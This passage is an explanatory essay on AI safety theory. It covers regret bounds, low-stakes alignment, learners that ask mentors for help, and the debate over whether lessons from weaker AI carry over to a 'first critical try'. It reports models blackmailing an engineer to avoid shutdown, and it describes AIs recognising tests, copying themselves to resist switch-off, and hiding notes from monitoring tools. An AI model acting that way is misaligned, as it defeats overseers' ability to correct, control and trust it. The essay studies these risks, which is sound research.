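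The same approach works when the player chooses many numbers at once, such as the parameters of a model, and incurs a loss that depends on all of them. The standard proofs require the loss to be convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. After each round, a method called online gradient descent changes the parameters a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Developers train neural networks in much the same way. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that the regret of this method after T rounds is at most (3/2) × G × D × √T, where D is the greatest distance between any two options and G is the steepest rate at which the loss can change with distance. The bound holds even if the next round is unlike any earlier one. Because the bound on total regret grows with the square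 root of T, playing four times as many rounds halves the bound on average regret.

G × D is also the most a player can lose in a single round by choosing one option over another. In the guessing game, the player can lose at most 1 per round. If the player could lose everything they had in one round, the bound would exceed that amount and so guarantee nothing.

### Low-stakes decisions

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described when a guarantee of this kind would be enough for AI safety. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This excludes any AI that could corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans before anyone retrains it.

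Christiano's target is that the AI should achieve a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intend. The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the total number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that a single decision can matter. To find it, imagine that the AI makes one decision and an aligned system makes every later one. ρ is the largest difference in expected value that the one decision could make.
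- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. A model that has learned from everything up to decision 500 is ready to make decision 500 + k.
- O(...) means "at most this much, apart from a constant factor".

Suppose each decision can lose at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on total loss over a million decisions is $10 × 100 × √1,000,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound is $10 million, or ten cents per decision. If the AI stays in use for long enough, the average loss becomes negligible.

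This setting removes most of the worry about distribution shift. Suppose a tax law changes and a customer-service model starts giving wrong answers. Each wrong answer does at most ρ harm, and after about k of them the company has a model trained on questions about the new law. Getting the answers right may take several rounds of retraining, but the total harm is small. The company doesn't have to foresee the law or test the model on it in advance.

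To support this, Christiano imagines a history in which an aligned system makes every decision, then replaces those decisions in order, one at a time, with the ones the real AI made, until the whole history is real. Each replacement reduces the value of the outcome by at most ρ, and these reductions add up to the AI's total shortfall. That sum has the same form as regret in the guessing game. Constant retraining would therefore keep the shortfall within the target if the losses were convex and people could calculate the value of every decision.

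Christiano's definition of ρ also shows where the argument stops working. If one decision could let an AI disempower humanity, later aligned decisions would not undo it. In that case, ρ would be the value of humanity's whole future, and the bound would be useless. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires ρk to be small relative to the total value at stake.

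Even when that condition holds, the argument has gaps, and Christiano pointed out several. The proof does not apply to neural networks because their losses are not convex, so training that reduces the loss step by step may not reach the lowest possible loss. Christiano expected a similar bound to hold in practice, because the same difficulty would limit the aligned model that serves as the standard, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This expectation is reasonable, and he said the experiments he knew of were consistent with it, but the bound is not guaranteed.

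People cannot calculate the value of every decision, because some consequences take years to appear. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this problem of finding a good training target, and left catastrophes to separate research.

He also warned that low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Even if safeguards forced every big change to infrastructure or government to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI could still ruin the world if humans did not understand what it was doing, because nobody would recognise any of the pieces as a mistake. Retraining would not help, since it corrects only the behaviour that graders mark as bad. Kasirzadeh's gradual route to catastrophe could involve such decisions.

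Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, try to fill this gap with debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the result. They sketch how a developer might argue that a somewhat superhuman AI researcher was safe to use inside a company. One copy of the AI discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code. Another works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Training through debate is supposed to bring the share of dishonest answers below a known limit, and continued training during use is supposed to keep it there.

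On this plan, the developer largely creates the low stakes by restricting what the AI can touch and how long it can work undisturbed. But the AI's research papers leave the data centre. If a company used a subtly false result to train its next system, the harm might appear months later in a system with far more freedom, and resetting the data centre would not repair it. Buhl and colleagues do not think a strong version of their argument is possible yet. Among other things, it needs a way to prove that a model isn't deliberately avoiding certain strategies during training to keep training from reinforcing them.

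### Sums and products

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that can make irreparable errors. It calls any such error a catastrophe, including a serious medical mistake, so its results apply to harms far smaller than existential ones. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding an irreparable error in that round, given that none has happened so far. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds without such an error, whereas a learner in standard online learning tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs.

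Suppose an AI makes a million decisions and a thousand of them are mistakes. That 0.1% error rate would be excellent for many products. Now suppose that each mistake has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. If we score each decision by humanity's chance of surviving it, a correct decision scores 1 and a mistake scores 0.99. The scores add up to 999,990 out of a possible million. But humanity has to survive every decision, so its chance of surviving them all is the product of the scores, 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.

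Getting better at the task doesn't necessarily help. This AI's thousand mistakes in a million decisions are what one would expect if mistakes grew with √T, where T is the number of decisions, as the regret bound for online gradient descent does. After 100 million decisions, such an AI would have made 10,000 mistakes. Its error rate would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%, but with a 1% chance that each mistake is fatal, the chance of having survived them all would be 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero.

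Ordinary harms, such as product recalls that a company can pay for, can be judged by their total. But if any mistake could end everything, a 99% chance of surviving a thousand mistakes requires the risk from each to be about 1 in 100,000. A learner must therefore make almost no mistakes or only nearly harmless ones. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal than no-regret learning. They want the total extra chance of an irreparable error, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This is possible in principle because a learner that expects a longer run can be more cautious from the start.

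### Asking for help

A learner can't find out by experiment which actions are irreparable. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no strategy does better than choosing at random.

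Some earlier theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its present position. By that standard, an agent that has landed in Hell succeeds whatever it does, since all its remaining options are equally bad. The follow-up paper instead compares the agent's whole history with that of someone who started from the same place and may have gone to Heaven.

In both papers the learner can ask a mentor for help, as a surgical robot might ask the doctor supervising it. The mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, and the learner copies it. The learner learns only from these answers and doesn't observe the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. A learner that always asked would be as safe as its mentor but would save nobody any work, so Plaut and colleagues also require the share of rounds in which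 it asks to shrink to zero.

The learner then needs some way to apply an answer to situations the mentor hasn't seen. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the answer from one in the other reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. The follow-up paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

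A perfectly safe mentor and local generalization are not enough on their own to prevent irreparable errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause such an error as the run gets longer. This is true even if the learner knows in advance every situation it will face.

The proof places all possible situations on a line and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in another. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions the learner asks, so it has to guess in most sections.

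With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of the 900,000 rounds that fall in them. Local generalization keeps the average risk of disaster from a wrong guess to 1 in 40,000. But with 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding disaster throughout, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

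The mentor's rule in this construction is arbitrary, as if set by a separate coin toss for each section. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the learner can succeed if the mentor's rule comes from a known family of rules that is simple enough for standard online learning. Suppose a doctor sends every patient with a spot above a certain size for more tests. A learner that knows the rule has this form needs only a few answers to narrow down the cutoff.

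Their algorithm gives a weight to each rule the mentor might be following, queries the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the answers. It usually acts on a rule drawn at random according to these weights, but first it measures how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor chose the same action. If the distance is too great, it queries the mentor instead. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one nearly harmless. As the run gets longer, both the total extra chance of disaster and the share of rounds with a query go to zero.

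That result covers only avoiding disaster, which an agent might manage without doing anything useful. The follow-up paper extends it to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world where their actions have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues believe it is the first formal proof that an agent can earn high rewards while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unlimited environment without resets. The result matters because it shows that irreversibility alone doesn't make safe learning impossible.

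The algorithm in the follow-up paper has to ask its mentor a great many questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the algorithm asks on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions in T rounds. With ten numbers, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 530,000 questions in a million rounds. Even over a trillion rounds, the mentor would have to answer in more than a quarter of them. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that giving the agent some data to start with could improve them considerably. The algorithm also has to measure distances between situations perfectly. In practice this would require a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

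### The missing mentor

These results guarantee that a learner will be almost as safe as its mentor, which is valuable only if the mentor is safe. A supervising surgeon has seen many operations, including some that went wrong, and has learned from others who have seen more. No one has comparable experience of an AI that could disempower humanity. If such an AI recognised that its situation was unfamiliar and asked its supervisors what to do, the situation might be just as unfamiliar to them.

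Plaut, Zhu and Russell think every high-stakes use of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". That would be a demanding rule for the most advanced systems, since companies want them largely for work that people can't do.

People can sometimes give good advice about things they have never experienced, but only if they have a theory that applies beyond past cases. Physicists had such a theory when they calculated, before the first atomic explosion, whether it could ignite the atmosphere. There is no comparably reliable theory of how advanced AI systems behave. Another AI could give the advice, perhaps with humans judging debates about it, but people would then need a way to know that this AI is safe in situations no human has faced.

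A human mentor who doesn't understand a situation may also advise the AI to stop. This could be the best use of a mentor in new conditions, because recognizing that a situation is strange takes less knowledge than finding the right action. If stopping is always safe, though, the AI might not need a mentor to tell it to stop.

### Declining to act

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and any other situation is more unfamiliar the farther it is from that one. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can fall with distance but not abruptly.

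They first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose situations come from a distribution in which the average distance is infinite, which can happen even when every distance is finite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. For any such distribution, there are rewards under which an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

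To prove this, let the reward for committing at distance d be 1 − L × d. The agent could have abstained in the first round and received zero, so committing incurs a regret of at least L × d − 1. Since the average of d is infinite, the average of L × d − 1 is too. Regret in this model compares the agent with the best choice in each round, so no round's regret is negative, and later successes cannot reduce the total.

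The same reasoning applies if the agent commits with some fixed probability or first waits for a fixed number of rounds. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option at least once, which this theorem rules out. The theorem depends on extreme situations being common enough to make the average infinite. If they are rarer, the expected loss from a reckless first step may be large but not infinite.

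Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret will shrink to zero when every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose each situation's distance from familiar ones equals the number of rounds, T. Committing earns 1 each time in one possible world and loses about L × T each time in another, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in without committing. If it never commits, it gives up T in the good world, and if it commits even once, it loses about L × T in the bad one. Either way, its regret in one of the worlds grows in proportion to T, so its average regret there does not shrink to zero.

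Between these extremes, an agent can learn safely by starting from what it knows. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a region around the familiar situation and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each until committing there proves harmful. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is about 14 for a million rounds and only about 28 for a trillion. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero. Within the region, the agent can learn by trial and error, the approach the correction argument supports, because local smoothness limits how bad any error there can be.

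Abstaining may not always be safe. A self-driving car on a motorway can't do nothing, and a company that switched off an AI that hospitals and power grids depended on would also cause harm. One developer's abstention also doesn't stop another from going ahead. Abstaining is most valuable before people rely on a system, when they can carry on as before without it.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model also leaves out errors that are irreparable however long the agent continues. In their setting, an error can be ruinous for a run of a given length, but any particular error would hardly affect the average over a long enough run. For example, a loss of a million units is disastrous over a thousand rounds but trivial over a trillion. Extinction would end the run, so there would be no later rounds over which to average the loss. They suggest that future models should include traps that an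 agent can never escape. The follow-up paper by Plaut and colleagues already allows such traps, but its agent needs a mentor to avoid them.

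## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to dangerous ones

No one has experience keeping a very powerful AI safe, but people can practise on weaker ones. They can find and fix faults in these weaker systems and hope the fixes will still work on systems whose failure would be irreversible. Whether the fixes will work there depends on transfer, the degree to which a safety result from one setting holds in another.

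Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that such practice will be enough. In 2022 he wrote that people must succeed on the "first critical try" at alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He defended the idea at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Readers of the essay applied the idea to an asteroid heading for Earth. The first rocket launch is not a critical try if there is time to see it miss and launch another. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

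### The critical-try argument

The argument has four premises:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity if it tried.
2. From then on, people are safe only if the AI doesn't try, so their safety depends on its motives.
3. Until then, people can study motives only in AI that lacks this ability. Any experiment on an AI that has it would already be a critical try.
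4. Gaining the ability changes an AI's circumstances, which may change its behaviour.

If all four are true, the most important test of a safety method will come in conditions where nobody has tried it, and nobody will be able to fix the method if it fails.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He says it isn't obvious that any single AI will ever be able to take over, and he wants people to make sure that none can. He adds that each new system might be slightly more likely than the last to succeed if it tried, so people might not know when they were making the first critical try.

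Dangerous systems could arrive soon. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In a Toronto lecture, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

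While an AI is too weak to take over, developers can argue that it is safe for that reason. Carlsmith expects many safety arguments for the next few systems to take this form. But relying on an AI's weakness is also a critical try if a mistake about that weakness could be fatal. A company could therefore fail by wrongly trusting an AI's motives or by wrongly believing that the AI is too weak for its motives to matter.

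Yudkowsky uses an example to illustrate why motives are hard to study in advance. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would be honest with a billion. A person who repays the ten dollars could still steal the billion without having changed or become any cleverer, because they can see for themselves when stealing is worthwhile.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, listed several reasons why AI might behave differently once it is dangerous. The dangerous AI may have a new design or be trained in a new way. It may also change its mind. If thousands of copies spend months doing research and arguing about strategy and philosophy, they will encounter ideas that no short test contained.

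Kokotajlo's most important reason is that an AI may recognise a test. Crash-test dummies are useful because a car behaves the same way with dummies as with people. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and no engineer can read the code.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an AI is safe if an ill-meaning AI can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a new AI would take over if it could, and they give it a test that a well-meaning AI always passes. If an ill-meaning AI would pass only 5% of the time, a pass should lower their estimate to about 5%. If the ill-meaning AI usually recognises the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass should lower their estimate only to about 47%.

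### Learning something and learning enough

Carlsmith separates three claims that people who discuss critical tries often conflate: that failure would be final, that nobody can learn anything beforehand, and that nobody can learn enough beforehand.

Every existential catastrophe is final, so finality alone doesn't show that one is likely or give reason for alarm. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. A small experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that killed everyone, but the experiment may still be reasonable if there is evidence that this is extremely unlikely.

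Researchers can learn some things before an AI is capable of taking over. They can run experiments, study failures that do limited damage and perhaps catch an AI attempting a takeover it is too weak to complete. People also sometimes succeed at very hard things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Before it, NASA had sent astronauts around the moon and rehearsed everything but the last part of the descent.

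That leaves the claim that weaker AI can't teach people enough, which Carlsmith considers the core of the worry and Yudkowsky says is what he means. Yudkowsky's 2022 text, which Carlsmith quotes, already allowed that "We can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where many of these debates take place, compares the confusion to one flatmate asking whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and the other replying that selling paintings brings in money.

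Tries also differ in how new they are. Kokotajlo contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to a space station and back. Both flights could kill the crew, but the first rocket will have to work in a vacuum and weightlessness, which no earlier rocket has done, while the new capsule's flight differs from the earlier ones only in who is aboard.

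### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Whether humanity ever has to make a critical try depends partly on whether one AI could take over alone or would need other AIs. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage and asks whether people could build advanced AI without ever giving it such an advantage.

| Kind | What it means | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
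| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs. | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and has the means to coordinate. | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if enough AIs sought it within a short period, even without coordinating. | Harder still, because stopping AIs from communicating would not be enough |
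| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose power if enough AIs sought it over a long period, even without coordinating. | Easier than for the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and stop each attempt |

Using AIs to prevent any single AI from taking over may make it possible for them to take over together. People might need superintelligent security software to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise one whose work they can't follow. Carlsmith suggests that people could rely less on AI guards by using tools that don't pursue goals of their own, technology that humans can verify, and defences that are much easier to build than to break. He also suggests blocking private communication between AIs, though he thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

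AIs could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or a natural disaster might make it easier for all of them to seize power at once. One AI's visible rebellion might prompt others to join in because they wanted to share the gains or expected people to tighten controls afterwards. If two AIs escape from laboratories six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, but they may not have if the escapes are a few days apart.

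These cases require more than one AI to go wrong, while a unilateral takeover requires only one. This makes a disaster less likely if the AIs' faults are independent, but AIs that share a design or training method may also share faults. Yudkowsky objects that using AIs to restrain one another doesn't remove the critical try, because humanity would have no second chance if the arrangement failed. He is right, but the arrangement could still make failure less likely.

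People could also lose control before any AI or group of AIs could take it from them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the most likely early problem was competition that gradually rewarded companies and governments for removing humans from decisions. In that case, the critical try would be the decision to start a process that people could not or would not stop.

### Checkpoints for intervention

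Some critics of existential risk think people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it harmed them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this view from press articles, books and interviews, and call it the checkpoints for intervention argument. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints:

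- They would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and computer chips.
- They would have to automate the whole economy, since until then the AI would need human workers.
- They would have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They would have to fail to switch it off once it became a threat.

According to this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each checkpoint. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that might destroy the world is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether humans wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

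Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints are of little use once a superintelligence exists. The system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into weapons systems without anyone granting it access. It could foresee an attempt to switch it off, and it could have copied itself elsewhere or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

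They put more hope in the decision about whether to build a superintelligence at all. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build one, and then agree not to. New abilities have often surprised developers, and the tools for interpreting what happens inside a model can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Competition also encourages companies to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

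Their case against the later checkpoints depends on a strong definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including persuasion and planning. An AI that was much better than people at research but no better at deceiving them might still need human-run power stations and chip factories, and people might be able to switch it off. The later checkpoints are therefore most useful for AI that is only somewhat superhuman, which is also the AI from which researchers could learn most about its successors.

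OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was more encouraging, but the company was responding to a failure it could see. The argument depends on people stopping before there is a visible failure, even when a system seems to be working well.

### Two spacecraft and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky uses three historical failures to show how little a recovery plan or earlier experience may help when nobody can start again.

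NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers couldn't reach it, but they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could no longer send a correction, and NASA never heard from the lander again.

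NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up for eleven months and exploded when the engine started. No test on the ground reproduced eleven months of leakage without gravity, even though NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers.

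In 1929 France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on lessons from the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, giving them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster than expected, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

Yudkowsky argues that people who find reassurance in small steps commit a fallacy of composition, assuming that a whole must have some property because its parts do. An army can lose a soldier and learn from it, but a country can't necessarily lose a war and try again. A new shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but will usually go out of business if it runs out of money. Similarly, a developer can correct thousands of faults in AI models and still get only one chance with an AI that could take over.

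Readers corrected Yudkowsky's account of the Maginot Line. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, pointed out that France had built the line to channel an attack through the Low Countries, where the Allied armies could meet it head-on. The Allies lost because other German forces came through the Ardennes, broke through weak parts of the front and encircled them. Another reader credited new German weapons and tactics, such as the gliders and portable bunker-destroying explosive that German troops used to capture the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael. These corrections do little to weaken Yudkowsky's point, because French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes and the high command had ignored them.

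Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a more serious problem in the comments. Germany also had only one chance to beat the French defences, and it succeeded. One side usually wins a war, so having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. Byrnes thinks the difficulty comes from the differences between safe tests and the real situation, and from how hard the task itself is. A general only has to make fewer mistakes than the enemy, while a spacecraft has to survive heat, vibration, radiation and vacuum. He agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment is more like the spacecraft.

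An AI attempting a takeover would also risk failing on its first attempt. But Byrnes is very sceptical that people would respond to a failed attempt in a way that prevented later ones. If they didn't, humanity might have to stop every attempt, because a single success would be enough for AI to take over.

Yudkowsky also chose examples that ended in failure. Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt at a Mars landing and worked for years before the fatal update. After losing Mars Observer, NASA built Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments and reached Mars in 1997. His cases prove that careful people can fail at a critical try, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

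A former aerospace engineer commented on Yudkowsky's essay that about half of the early CubeSats, small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts, never made contact after launch or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. The engineer credits most of this improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to suppliers whose parts had already flown. Experience carried over well when the next satellite was nearly the same as the last.

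### The case for learning from weaker AI

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn from failures before it. He wrote that Yudkowsky often equivocates between these two claims. He argued that researchers already had small-scale examples of alignment failures, as well as standards for understanding models that they could not yet meet, and that they could work on both by trial and error.

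Christiano also denied that alignment methods must survive one drastic change from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training and checking an AI as it gradually becomes more capable. Google DeepMind bases the same hope on approximate continuity. Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance by building weaker models that tried to look better behaved than they were.

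Yet he expected institutions to find the problem harder because it requires careful reasoning. Companies usually fix a fault because it ruins the product. They can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so "reality doesn't force us to solve the problem", and they have no clear sign of which small-scale failures resemble the dangerous one. Knowledge also has to reach the people who need it. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, at least two specialists had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions of the accident. The manuals forbade those conditions, but the control room didn't display the key value, which operators had to get from a computer in another building.

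Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the essay, used probability to argue for learning from weaker AI. He argued that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can change that chance substantially by using less capable AI to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do useful safety research. How much they change it depends on how long they have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how similar those systems are to the next ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky often explains why some kinds of preparation would fail but rarely addresses the most plausible reasons to expect preparation to help.

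Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that if a kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in AI that is too weak to take over, and if it appears late, earlier AI doesn't have it and can do a lot of safety work first. This argument is weakest for misalignment that appears early but stays hidden, because researchers would have nothing to study and would be wrong to trust the AI's help.

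Greenblatt also doubts that there is a single critical try to prepare for. The critical try might be the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, the whole process of handing safety research to AI, or the superintelligence that the AI doing that research eventually builds. He thinks most of the difficulty is in handing the research to AI that will do it well.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will help build the next. If there were only one, and people were as optimistic about their own projects as they usually are, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance that at least one fails is 5/9 (about 56%). The critical tries would end once some AI found a dependable way to align all its successors.

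Developers could make a future try less new or less critical. Kokotajlo suggests tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use. He also suggests layers of monitoring and rewarding AIs for cooperating, so that a failure would do less damage. But companies in a race may not take the time. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, AIs told their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation without slowing down, and the executives overruled them.

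### Methods with no special reason to break

Iteration can also fail if no one notices a fault. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably fix a problem if they can see it and try again, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which that cycle breaks down. It may break down because AI improves too quickly or deliberately hides its aims. It can also break down when people train AI to produce results they approve of, because that rewards results that look good even if they have hidden faults. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator. The generator works, but anyone can turn it into a bomb, and nobody thought to ask about that.

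Repeated testing helps only if the tests examine whatever might go wrong. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Byrnes gave the example of people who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on up to full size would not help them. If ignition happens only above some threshold, every test below it will seem reassuring. A smaller explosion would help if it let physicists measure a quantity they needed to calculate the threshold. Byrnes says people often put their hopes in gradual AI progress without explaining how the earlier steps make the later ones safer.

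Christiano prefers methods that have no particular reason to fail at the point where AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. If a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand those of today's models. If it depends on an AI being unable to tell tests from real use, they can measure how often current models tell the two apart. These checks show whether the method is becoming less reliable, though they don't guarantee that it will work on the next model.

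By this standard, training an AI on the approval of human graders is a poor choice. It may work well while the graders can follow what the AI is doing but begin to fail when they can't, which is likely to happen as the AI surpasses human ability. That may also be when the AI becomes dangerous. Training against a tool that reads an AI's internal workings carries a similar risk, because the AI may learn to represent its plans in a form the tool can't detect. Christiano points out that researchers can look for this problem in weak models.

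Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture objected that AI may change in ways that defeat such methods once it operates in the real world. For example, it might start keeping notes on the internet, where tools that examine only the model itself would miss them. Christiano asked why this would happen at the same time as AI became catastrophically dangerous, and not earlier, when researchers could study it. Alfour replied that the two need not coincide, and that the change would only have to come too late for researchers to finish studying it.

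Alfour's reply shifts the dispute from whether there will be any warning to how long it will last. Three years might be enough to develop and test a new method, but three weeks would hardly be enough to agree on what had gone wrong.

### How much carries over

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Greenblatt agree that people can learn something from weaker AI and that some failure could be final. They disagree about how likely a safety method is to work on the first AI that can take over, given that it has worked on AI that can't. Greenblatt calls this a quantitative disagreement and thinks Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle it.

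Yudkowsky thinks success with anything like current methods is so unlikely that no wise engineer would attempt it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race to have AI build its own successors. His overall estimate is somewhat lower because governments might agree to slow the companies down. Marks gives no number but thinks preparation can reduce the danger substantially. According to Patel, Christiano now expects fixes to current methods to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI will work out a solution along the way.

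Several approaches together could have much better odds than any one of them. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, and one success was enough, the overall chance of success would be about 78%. But if all three relied on tests that a dangerous AI would recognise, they would probably fail together, and the chance would stay close to 40%.

A method that has worked on ten generations of models has kept working through nine transitions between generations. How much this should raise confidence that it will work on the eleventh generation, the first able to take over, depends on whether that ability makes the tenth transition different from the earlier nine.

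## What current models show about safety carrying over to new conditions

Nobody can safely test whether a safety method will work on an AI that could take over, but researchers can measure how well it still works under smaller changes in conditions. In 2025 and 2026, they compared how models behaved in conversation and as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email or a command line. They also compared single agents with teams, and short tasks with long ones. Because of a configuration error, Anthropic also learned how several models behaved when they were connected to the real internet but had been told they were not.

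Safety training carried over well across some of these changes and badly across others. Developers often found out which only afterwards.

### Advice and action

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an agent with access to a company's email reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from different companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

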